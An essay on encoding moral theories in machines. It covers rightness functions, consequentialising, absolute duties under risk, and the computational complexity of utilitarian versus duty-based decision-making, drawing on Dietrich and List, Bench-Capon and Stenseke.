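Most of the planners and learning systems described so far give each option a score and choose the highest-scoring one. People who believe in duties, rights or virtues don't usually reach their verdicts this way, so comparing their views with welfarist ones requires a format that suits both. Rightness functions suit both because they specify which available options are permissible without specifying why. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, used these functions to work out which moral theories amount to a single ranking of options, and how to represent the rest.

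### When one ranking is enough

A menu is the set of available options. A theory fits a single ranking if the permissible options on every menu are exactly those that rank at least as high as everything else on it. Utilitarianism fits by design. For the home-care service, total welfare is 19 under rota A, 18 under C and 17 under B, so A is permissible whenever it is available, and C is permissible when the menu contains only B and C.

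Politeness doesn't fit, as Dietrich and List show with an example from Sen. A polite dinner guest doesn't take the biggest piece of cake:

| Pieces on offer | Permissible |
|---|---|
| Big, medium, small | Medium, small |
| Medium, small | Small |

A ranking can give the first result only if it places the medium piece at least as high as the small one. The medium piece would then also be permissible on the second menu, but there it is the biggest piece.

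By a theorem that Dietrich and List adapt from Marcel Richter's work, a theory fits some ranking exactly when it always meets the following condition. Take any option *x* on a menu. If, for each option *y* on that menu, *x* is permissible on some menu that includes *y* (possibly a different menu for each *y*), then *x* must be permissible on the original menu. Politeness fails this test. The medium piece is permissible on the first menu, where both the medium and small pieces are available, so the condition requires it to be permissible on the second, but politeness forbids it there.

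The theorem allows rankings that are not transitive, which a program can't store as one score per option. For example, a satisficing theory might permit any option whose total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. A total of 16 is then good enough against 20, and 20 is good enough against 25, but 16 is not good enough against 25. This theory seems to need facts about the menu only if the comparisons have to be transitive, though Dietrich and List say that it can't be represented without such facts.

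The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes two conditions that guarantee a complete and transitive ranking if every finite menu can occur and always has a permissible option. Contraction consistency means that a permissible option stays permissible when other options are removed. Expansion consistency means that if two options are permissible on one menu, then on any larger menu either both are permissible or neither is. Politeness violates the first condition. The satisficing theory violates the second, because 16 and 20 are both permissible when they are the only options, but only 20 remains permissible when 25 is added.

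### Redescribing the options

Consequentialising a moral theory means finding a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. For example, we might treat a broken promise as part of the outcome and give a very low rank to any outcome that contains one. Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that every plausible theory has a consequentialist equivalent if we understand outcomes broadly enough, while Campbell Brown has argued that there are limits to which theories can be consequentialised.

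Dietrich and List show that any moral theory can be represented as a ranking of options if we may describe the options as we like. For example, we can replace "taking the medium piece" with "taking the medium piece when the menu is big, medium and small". Each option described this way occurs on only one menu, so we can rank all the permissible options above all the others. This works even for a theory that picks its permissible options at random.

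For a programmer, such a ranking is just a list of verdicts. Three pieces of cake make seven possible menus and 12 redescribed options. Twenty pieces make over a million menus and about 10.5 million redescribed options, and the ranking still doesn't cover a twenty-first piece. Fisher and colleagues report that the group on formalisation at the Dagstuhl seminar reached a similar conclusion. Any theory can be consequentialised by building enough of the context into the "consequences", but doing so is then not very useful for encoding the theory in a machine.

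A shorter redescription can still be useful. For example, a program can compute the single feature "taking the biggest piece on offer" for any menu. A good test of a redescription is therefore whether it is much shorter than the list of verdicts it replaces.

### Listing what matters

Dietrich and List's own method represents a theory as a list of the properties that matter in each context and a ranking of sets of those properties. An option is permissible if its set of these properties ranks at least as high as every alternative's. In the cake example, the only property that matters is being the biggest piece on offer, and lacking it ranks above having it, which gives the right verdict on both menus.

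The method can also handle what looks like a circle of preferences. In an example based on Larry Temkin's work, a planner can do one of three things:

- cure one young person of a terminal illness, for a total welfare of 5,000;
- save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, for a total of 10,000;
- save several billion people from a very slight impairment, for a total of 15,000.

Many people would help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but the one rather than the billions. Dietrich and List call an option disrespectful if someone would lose far more under it than any single person would lose under some available alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when the planner could have cured the one person's terminal illness instead. If every option that isn't disrespectful ranks above every option that is, and options are otherwise ranked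 by total welfare, all three verdicts follow from a transitive ranking. The ranking also implies that the planner should help the 10,000 when all three options are available, a case the three intuitions leave open.

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, describes Dietrich and List's approach as a rebranded and more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method of scoring options by their features. The objection is that it doesn't explain what makes a property matter. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea for the taste, and the coffee always comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. The colour of the cup alone would predict every choice correctly, but a machine that learned to choose by colour would choose wrongly as soon as someone swapped the cups. The Dagstuhl group asked whether a moral machine needs only the right verdicts or the right reasons as well.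 This example suggests that it needs the right reasons if it will ever face a new kind of case.

### Fewer inputs and fewer conflicts

In this format, utilitarianism is about as simple as a theory can be. The only property that matters is total welfare, which matters in every context and depends on nothing except the option. Other theories require additional facts:

| Theory | Facts needed besides the option itself | Same verdicts whoever is choosing | Always permits something |
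|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | None | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfy as many people's entitlements as possible | What each person is entitled to | Yes | Yes |
| Maximise your own welfare | Who is choosing | No | Yes |
| Never kill anyone yourself | Who is choosing | No | No |
| Don't take the biggest piece | What else is on offer | Yes | Yes |

For the first three theories, each option is a list of everyone's welfare. For the ban on killing, each option also specifies who does the killing.

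A single quantity also saves the programmer from writing rules for conflicts. Ten duties can conflict in 45 pairs, and there are 1,024 combinations of duties that an act might violate. If each duty has a fixed weight and the weights are summed, ten numbers are enough. Jonathan Dancy and other particularists deny that fixed weights can work, because they think the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. Illegality usually counts against an act, for instance, but it can count in favour of an act that protests against an unjust law. A programmer who agreed with Dancy might have to consider the combinations one by one.

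### One goal for every agent

In a case from Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare nine of them if a visitor, Jim, kills the tenth. A theory that minimises deaths requires Jim to accept, while one that forbids people to kill requires him to refuse, and the captain then kills all ten. Dietrich and List point out that the second theory permits the ten deaths when Jim is choosing but forbids them when the captain is, so a program that applies it must take into account who is choosing. *Duty and Doubt* gives a similar example, in which neglecting your own children would let you ensure that more children are lovingly cared for.

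A shared goal makes it much easier to coordinate several machines. Suppose a service has two care robots, each assigned to one client and programmed to count that client's welfare double. Each robot can spend an hour giving its own client 2 units of welfare or the other client 3. Its own client's 2 units count as 4, so each robot helps its own client, and each client gets 2 units. If each robot had helped the other's client, both clients would have got 3, which is better by either robot's measure. Robots that both maximise total welfare avoid this problem, and their designer can test one scoring function for the whole fleet. The drawback is that neither robot has a special obligation to its own client, which many people would want a carer to have.

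### Separability across people

Adding up welfare also reduces the data a program needs. If two rotas differ only in how they treat two clients out of 10,000, the program can compare the rotas by looking only at those two clients. It can estimate each person's welfare separately and revise one estimate when new information about that person arrives. The sum also lets a learning system use each week's total welfare as its reward.

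Some welfarist formulas, such as maximin and rank-weighted sums, lack this feature. A duty to give people with equal needs equal care also lacks it, since whether one client's visits are fair depends on what everyone else receives. But counting satisfied entitlements has the feature even though it isn't welfarist, because each entitlement adds to the count independently of the others.

### Always returning an answer

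In the burning building scenario, the utilitarian robot always had a permitted plan, but a robot that had to avoid both injuries and fire damage had none. Strict duties can also leave a machine with no permitted option. On one theory that Dietrich and List describe, an option is permissible only if it violates no rights, so nothing is permissible when every option violates a right.

A designer can fill the gap by changing how comparisons lead to verdicts. If the theory can't compare some options, the program can permit every option that no alternative beats. This fails if the comparisons form a circle, with *x* better than *y*, *y* better than *z*, and *z* better than *x*. The program can then permit the options that beat or tie with the most alternatives, in this case all three. This method always permits at least one option from a finite menu. But under the strict theory of rights, it would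 permit every option whenever all of them violate a right, even if one violates far more rights than the others.

Welfarist theories can also fail to return an answer. Suppose the satisficing theory permits only options that reach at least 0.8 times the best available total. If there are two options and each totals −10, the threshold is 0.8 × −10 = −8, so the theory permits neither.

### A rule for uncertainty

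In an example from Frank Jackson, a doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which. Drug A is clearly the right one to prescribe, even though it is certain not to be the best choice, so "do whatever is most likely to be best" is a bad rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the complete cure a utility of 100, the partial cure 90 and death −100. Drug A then has an expected utility of 90, while drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.

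A utilitarian who already has a number for each outcome needs only the probabilities to calculate expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that expected utility theory has a "special affinity" with theories that require people to maximise good consequences. But an outcome's utility does not logically have to equal its total welfare. It could be any increasing function of the total, such as one that gives extra weight to large losses. Expected utility theory leaves little room for acts that go beyond the call of duty, because it makes anything less than the best option impermissible.

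### Duties under risk

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) argues that absolute duties are much harder to extend to uncertain cases. In its example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may be acting on purpose or may be innocent. Anyone who holds that killing an innocent person is always wrong must then say how likely the skier's innocence has to be before shooting is wrong.

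Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers:

- **Any chance at all.** This forbids almost everything, since nearly every act has some tiny chance of violating a duty.
- **Only certainty.** The duty then almost never applies, since almost nothing is certain.
- **Some threshold in between.** This avoids both extremes but leads to a paradox.

Suppose the threshold is 5%. Two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The duty permits shooting either one, whether or not someone shoots the other. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so shooting both carries a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person, and the duty forbids it.

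A machine that makes many small decisions would face this problem constantly. If each decision carries a 0.1% risk, the combined risk passes 5% after 52 decisions. The programmer would have to decide whether the threshold applies to one decision, a day's decisions or everything the machine ever does. Someone who minimises expected wrongful deaths doesn't have to make this choice, because expected deaths add up. The expected number of wrongful deaths is 0.04 for each skier and 0.08 for both, so if the benefit of each shot outweighs 0.04 deaths, the combined benefit outweighs 0.08.

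Huemer gives a real case with the same structure. A court that convicts on anything less than certainty will almost inevitably punish someone innocent over enough trials. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent, it seems wrong to set up such a court, even if every trial meets a strict standard of proof.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that duties of this kind protect individuals, not groups. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if innocent, and the 4% chance is low enough to satisfy each claim. Nobody has a 7.84% chance of being innocent, so there is no reason to combine the risks. This is a good reply when the possible victims are different people. If several acts endanger the same person, the risks seem to combine, and a program would need to keep a running total of the risk to each person it might harm. The reply also allows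 a thousand such shootings, with about 40 innocent deaths expected, unless some other principle rules them out.

Another reply relies on the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is only foreseen. If the absolute duty covers only intended harm, a pilot who bombs a military target doesn't violate it by risking civilian deaths. Huemer objects that people can't be certain even of their own intentions. More seriously, the reply doesn't help with the skiers, because whoever shoots intends the harm and is unsure only whether the victim is innocent. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum looks for an alternative to making duties depend on probabilities.

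A designer could also give each violation a large but finite penalty. If killing an innocent person carries a penalty of 1,000 units and a shot brings a benefit of 50, shooting is permissible when the chance of innocence is below 5%. For a benefit of 10, the limit falls to 1%. This removes the paradox of the two skiers, but the duty is no longer absolute, since a benefit above 1,000 would justify killing someone known to be innocent.

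Welfarists face the same paradox if they give some goods absolute priority. Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, would be worse than losing any amount of lesser goods. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who could help poor people or support two artists at $10,000 each. If the chance of a masterpiece takes priority only above a 5% threshold, and each artist has a 4% chance of producing one, the donor should refuse each artist individually but support both together. Expected utility therefore fits readily only with theories that allow trade-offs at finite rates, which leximin does not.

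### One person's effect on the result

Privacy might also lead an engineer to prefer the sum to other welfarist formulas. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) studied how to distribute aid without revealing who is poor. They used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that changing one person's data has little effect on what anyone else can learn. They chose to maximise the sum of utilities, each between 0 and 1, because a single person at 0 makes both the product and the minimum 0, regardless of everyone else's utility.

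Suppose 100 people each have a utility of 1, and one person's utility drops to 0. The sum falls from 100 to 99, while the product and the minimum both fall from 1 to 0. Noise large enough to hide a change of 1 would barely affect a total near 100, but it would obscure a score that only ranges from 0 to 1.

Jacobsen and Kohli acknowledge that the sum ignores how welfare is distributed, but a designer who dislikes this can keep the privacy advantage by summing the square roots of people's welfare instead. With the same 100 people, that sum is 50 if half of them have 1 and half have 0, but 70.7 if everyone has 0.5. One person can still change it by at most 1. The privacy advantage comes from adding up terms that stay within fixed limits, and a moderate prioritarian formula does that as well as the plain sum does.

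### Rules a machine can follow

Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about which theories are easy to encode. If a machine only has to behave acceptably, without reasoning about ethics, a duty-based approach is "the simplest to implement". The designer removes the forbidden actions from the machine's list of options. Some online marketplaces work this way, offering trading programs only legal moves.

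Bench-Capon compares the approaches using Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent works or plays. In winter, those who worked have spare food, and those who played must ask for some or starve. The designer of a duty-based agent can delete "play" from the summer options. A consequentialist agent needs a function that evaluates outcomes and a search through possible futures, much like a chess program. It must also predict whether the others will work and share.

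The search is only as good as its model of the world. If the grasshopper arrives with a gun, an ant whose model contains no guns will refuse to share and get shot. An ant that follows a rule against sharing with idlers will also get shot, but it will have done what its rule required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even ordinary choices have indirect, long-term effects that are very hard to predict, and that this is arguably a worse problem for maximising consequentialists than for others.

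However, deleting "play" is a good idea only because the designer has already worked out that everyone will starve if they all play. The forecasting happens during design instead of while the machine runs. Bench-Capon therefore recommends rules for small, predictable systems and consequentialism for larger ones that are still well defined. Some duties also require forecasts when the machine acts. A car can check a speed limit from its speedometer and a map, but to obey "don't kill" it has to predict where a pedestrian will go.

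Logicians have developed ways to handle more complicated duties. Deontic logic adds symbols for what is obligatory and permissible, but its standard form can't represent a real conflict, because it treats being obliged both to do something and not to do it as a contradiction. Default logic treats rules as holding unless something overrides them. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you see a child drowning. Under one default you should keep the promise, under another you should save the child, and a priority between them determines which one you should follow. At Dagstuhl, John Horty presented work on a computational theory of moral reasoning based on default logic, and Marek Sergot discussed commands with priorities and exceptions. Fisher and colleagues note that logical formats can represent several competing moral theories and in principle allow engineers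 to prove that a system has the properties they intended.

Researchers have also encoded duty-based theories in proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. Lavanya Singh used one called Isabelle to encode Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims they could will everyone to follow. To show that making a false promise is wrong, such a system needs the premise that nobody would believe promises if everyone made false ones. Someone also has to choose how to describe the act, and a narrow enough description, such as lying only on one particular afternoon, might pass Kant's test. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller used Isabelle to check Alan Gewirth's argument for universal rights. Gewirth reasoned that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to the freedom and well-being that acting requires, and must therefore grant the same right to everyone else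 who acts for purposes. As with the machine-checked theorem about expected utility, the proof confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises but not that the premises are true.

Virtues are harder to write down than duties, but a designer can encode them as priorities. In Bench-Capon's system, it is selfish to put your own higher needs, such as pleasure, ahead of someone else's more basic ones, such as food. The program builds arguments for and against each action and uses these priorities to decide between them. It can also accept new arguments from other agents. A machine could instead learn virtues from examples of good conduct, although someone would have to choose the examples.

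Zhong and colleagues' table of work in machine ethics has 24 entries under rules, 16 under consequences and seven under virtues, with some papers appearing more than once. These numbers are evidence against the idea that only welfarist theories are practical to encode, though they don't show which approach works best.

### Whether the difficulty has moved

The Dagstuhl group discussed a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Suppose waiting reduces Jones's welfare by 1,000 units and the interruption reduces each viewer's by 0.001. A utilitarian program will wait if more than a million people are watching. By choosing to add up welfare and to enter 0.001 instead of 0, the programmer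 has already answered the moral question of whether many small pleasures can ever outweigh one person's agony.

Rules, like welfarist theories, rely on hard judgements about inputs. A ban on killing the innocent needs definitions of killing and innocence, and a list of exceptions. Bench-Capon thinks that foreseeing every exception is as impossible as foreseeing every consequence. Summing welfare does make the inputs easier to combine, particularly when nobody anticipated the combination.

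Most of this advantage comes from maximising a total and has little to do with welfare. Robert Nozick called the view that we should minimise rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". If we count every violation equally, whoever commits it, this view gives us one ranking of outcomes, one goal for all agents, separate terms to add up, an expected number of violations under risk, and an answer for every finite set of options. It isn't welfarist, but it is just as easy to encode as utilitarianism. The satisficing theory is welfarist but lacks some of these features.

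Whether a sum or a rule is easier to encode also depends on the data available. The home-care service could require a daily visit to every client and check each rota's timetable for those visits. To compare the totals of 19, 17 and 18, it has to estimate the welfare of three clients under three rotas on a common scale. But if half the staff are ill and no rota gives everyone a daily visit, the service can't use the rule to choose between rotas, though it can still use a sum of welfare estimates.

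## Is a theory that is easy to write down also easy to compute?

A sum of utilities can be written in one line of code, but a machine also has to find the option with the highest sum. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) worked out how hard such searches are using complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

### Measuring difficulty

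Complexity theorists count steps instead of seconds, because a faster computer still has to take the same steps. They call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*². Doubling *n* from 30 to 60 multiplies *n*² by four, but it multiplies an exponential such as 2ⁿ by about a billion. At a billion steps a second, 2³⁰ steps take about a second and 2⁶⁰ take about 37 years.

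P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. For example, a computer can quickly check that two groups of numbers have the same total, but finding out whether a list can be split into two such groups may take a long search. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

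These are worst-case results. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no efficient method solves every case exactly, but most cases that come up in practice may still be easy.

### Choosing one act or several

Stenseke first assumes the machine has an oracle that returns the value of any plan in one step, which sets aside the difficulty of prediction. To find the best of *n* single acts, the machine queries the oracle *n* times and picks the act with the highest value.

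Suppose instead that the home-care service is considering n changes to its routine and can adopt any combination of them. The changes may interact. For example, a later breakfast visit might help a client only if lunch moves too. The machine then has to evaluate all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of changes. If the order of the changes also matters, the number grows even faster.

| Possible acts | Best single act | Best set of up to two | Best set of any size | Best ordered plan |
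|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

Limiting the size of plans keeps the problem tractable. Without a limit, the machine has to check every set, because any set it skips might be the best, and it could not tell this from the answers for the others.

If the values of the changes add up, the machine can go through the list once and adopt every change with a positive value. Thirty changes then take 30 questions instead of 1,073,741,823.

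Utilitarians add up welfare across people, but the values of separate acts don't necessarily add up. Two visits on the same afternoon may do a client little more good than one. However, if each change affects only one client, and the changes don't compete for staff or money, the machine can plan for each client separately. With ten possible changes for each of three clients, that takes 3 × 1,023 = 3,069 questions. Maximin and Nash welfare allow the same shortcut, since improving one client's life never lowers the score under either theory.

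A problem can also be hard when a short list describes all the values. Suppose each change adds 1 unit of value, but some pairs of changes clash, and each clash subtracts 2 units. Dropping one of two clashing changes always raises the total value, so the best set is the largest one without clashes. Finding that set is NP-hard, even though the machine can quickly calculate the value of any given set.

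### Predicting what will happen

Real machines have no oracle, and one common tool for prediction is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each variable to the ones it directly affects, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no variables. For instance, a public holiday affects how many train operators are on duty, staffing and rain affect how stressed they are, and staffing and stress affect the chance of a runaway trolley. Eight yes-or-no variables have 256 possible combinations, and a hundred have 2¹⁰⁰.

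In an arbitrary network, it is NP-hard to calculate a probability exactly or even to approximate it with a guaranteed limit on the error. The difficulty depends on the network's structure. In a chain of *n* variables with *v* values each, where each variable depends only on the one before, a program can work along the links in about *n* × *v*² steps. A chain of a hundred yes-or-no variables takes about 400 steps. Networks that are nearly tree-shaped are also manageable, and approximation becomes easier if no probability is too close to zero. Stenseke warns that the real world may not meet these conditions, so a program that drops links to save time may calculate the wrong probabilities.

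Planning over time can make the computation harder. If a machine can always observe the full state of its world, it can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states, but that may not help when there are as many states as the 17 billion sets of visit totals for ten clients. If the machine observes only part of the state, even planning a limited number of steps ahead is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

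One of Stenseke's examples is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any child left alone may get into mischief. A care service with more clients than carers faces much the same problem. The general problem, called the restless bandit, is PSPACE-hard. Telling whether the best schedule achieves anything at all is just as hard, which rules out a guaranteed approximation. Researchers have found guarantees for a relaxed version, in which the number of visits must match the number of carers only on average, but such a schedule could require more carers on some days than the service employs.

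Giving several robots one shared goal makes them easier to design and test, but it doesn't make their best joint plan easy to find. If each robot sees a different part of the situation, the problem is even harder, and provably intractable in the worst case.

### Dividing goods among people

The choice of welfare function matters when people compete for the same things. Suppose the service has five donated items to divide between two clients. Both clients value the items at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and value any set of items at the sum of its items' values.

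| Utilities | Sum | Lowest utility | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 0) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| (17, 13) | 30 | 13 | 221 |
| (15, 15) | 30 | 15 | 225 |

Maximising the sum is easy when values are additive, because the program can give each item to whoever values it most. Here every division gives the same sum.

Maximin and Nash welfare both favour the equal split, which gives one client the items worth 8 and 7 and the other the rest. A fast method for maximising either formula could therefore be used to check whether a given list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. That problem is NP-complete, so maximising either formula is NP-hard. The same argument applies to a sum of square roots, and to any other anonymous formula that strictly meets the Pigou-Dalton condition, because they all rank an equal split above every unequal one with the same total.

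The sum is easy to maximise here because it is the same for (15, 15) and (30, 0). People who object to utilitarianism object to treating those two outcomes as equally good, so the saving in computer time is unlikely to persuade them.

The hard cases for two people also involve very large numbers. If 40 items are each worth a whole number from 1 to 10, their total is at most 400. A program can go through the items one by one and record which totals the first client could have reached, storing at most 401 of them. This shortcut fails as the number of people grows. Efficient methods exist for all three formulas if the service is dividing hours or money, which it can split as finely as it likes. The sum loses its advantage if items interact, as when a ramp is useless without a wheelchair, because the program can no longer assign each item separately.

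### Rule-following and learning

Rules appear to take less computation to apply than utilitarianism. Stenseke reports that Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in their 2020 work on judging whole plans, found that a program can check a plan against a list of duties in linear time, while checking whether it is permissible on utilitarian grounds is PSPACE-complete. For duties, the program looks at each action in the plan, but for utilitarianism it has to establish that no other plan would have a better outcome. The complexity of checking harm-avoidance principles fell between the two.

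That comparison concerns judging a plan that someone has already written. A robot must still search for a plan that gets a client washed and fed without violating any duty, and many planning problems are PSPACE-complete even without ethical constraints. A machine could avoid the search by storing the right action for every situation, but if 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, it would need over a billion entries, and someone would have to know the right action for each.

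Stenseke's analysis of the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would like them to treat us, suggests that finding out what everyone prefers is harder than doing the computation. Checking two actions against five preferences for each of 8 billion people takes 80 billion computations, which an ordinary computer could do in a minute or two.

Rules that a machine must justify for itself are harder to compute. Suppose the machine looks for the pattern of behaviour with the highest total welfare among those that are stable, meaning that nobody gains by deviating. Deciding whether any stable pattern reaches a given total is NP-complete. The problem is easier if people can coordinate on a shared signal, such as a traffic light, but finding the best such pattern is still NP-hard in most large games that have a short description. Formal logics for reasoning about duties range from tractable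 ones that can express little to undecidable ones.

Machines that learn from examples, as many virtue-based designs do, may be limited by the number of examples instead of by computing time. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation and any combination might get any verdict, a machine can't work out the verdict on a new situation from examples of other situations. If the verdict depends on a weighted sum of the facts, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, though the examples must still resemble the situations the machine will meet. A machine that starts out knowing nothing and learns by trial and error can also need exponentially many actions, some of which could hurt people.

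Stenseke therefore rejects the common view that duties are simply easier to compute than consequences, and concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible under any of these approaches. I think the first conclusion is more useful, since few people expected a perfect moral machine.

### What the hardness results assume

The count of 2ⁿ − 1 questions for arbitrary values and the undecidability results don't depend on any unproved assumption. The NP-hardness results imply intractability only if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, PSPACE-hard problems would remain intractable only if P ≠ PSPACE, so Stenseke's claim that they stay intractable even if P = NP is too strong.

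In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas. Under the hypothesis, any method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results derived from the hypothesis lose their support but may still be true. The algorithm also gives no new result for subset sum, the problem of finding numbers on a list that add up to a given target. That problem is closely related to dividing goods equally.

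The refutation changes little for a machine that has to act. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in any computer's memory.

Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a note from two years earlier, which cites years of failed attempts as one reason to believe both that P ≠ NP and that two other problems have no algorithms faster than those then known. The conjectures about those two problems have since been disproved, which might make us less confident that P ≠ NP. But the note gives more weight to the fact that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP quickly, a reason that applied only to P ≠ NP.

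Hardness in theory is also a poor guide to how hard typical cases are. Fortnow remarks in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need P = NP.

### Accepting an approximate answer

An approximation algorithm runs faster than an exact one but may not find the best answer, though there is a proven limit on how much worse its answer can be. For the donated items, a program could go from the most to the least valuable and give each to whichever client has less total value so far, which leaves the clients with 17 and 13. When two people have the same additive values, this method always gives the worse-off person at least five sixths of the highest minimum that any division could achieve.

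A satisficer who permits any division that reaches 0.8 of the best minimum could therefore always act permissibly by using this method. Stenseke sets approximation aside, partly because someone would have to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable, and the best available approximation to a solution worth 100 may be worth only 50. That is a fair reason for a theorist to study exact answers first, but satisficers already have to choose such a threshold for moral reasons.

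The strength of a guarantee can depend on whether we count holidays lost or holidays saved. Suppose each client has two trained carers, at least one of whom must work over a holiday, and the service wants to call in as few carers as possible. A simple method goes through the clients and, whenever neither carer is already working, calls in both. It never calls in more than twice the minimum, because any solution needs at least one carer from each of those pairs. With 50 clients and 100 carers, each trained for one client, the minimum is 50, but the simple method calls in all 100. This is within twice the smallest possible loss, but it saves none of the 50 holidays that the method could have saved.

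This is the vertex cover problem. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow cited the difficulty of improving on the factor of two as a result that relied on strong unproved assumptions. The relevant assumption, the unique games conjecture, is now a theorem, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists it among the results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Therefore, if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee a factor below two by any fixed margin. Last year's progress in mathematics strengthened this limit on approximation but removed the support for others.

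### Rules of thumb and the utilitarian standard

Rules of thumb have no such guarantee, but they can work well where conditions are stable. Limited computing power can occasionally help. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any given round by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If self-interested players know when the last round is, they can reason backwards from it and betray each other throughout. Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be stable if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

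Rule utilitarianism seems to offer a more principled way to save effort, since a machine can stop at a red light without calculating what would happen if it didn't, but its designers must first choose the rules. Twenty candidate rules form 1,048,575 possible codes, and because rules interact, designers can't work out a code's value by evaluating each rule separately. Evaluating even one code means predicting how a whole society would fare under it. The designers have the advantage of being able to take years over this instead of seconds, but they will have to settle for a good code without knowing that it is the best.

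Utilitarians can also reply that their theory is a standard of rightness, not a procedure for making decisions. Stenseke acknowledges this, but asks what a moral theory is for if it can't inform decisions. The standard can inform a decision without anyone finding the best option. Given estimates of welfare, comparing two rotas takes two evaluations, however many other rotas are possible. Sometimes a designer can also work out how far a result could fall short of the best one. The donated items are worth 30 in total, so no division can give the worse-off client more than 15. A program that has found a division giving that client 13 can stop, because the result is at most 2 units below the best possible.
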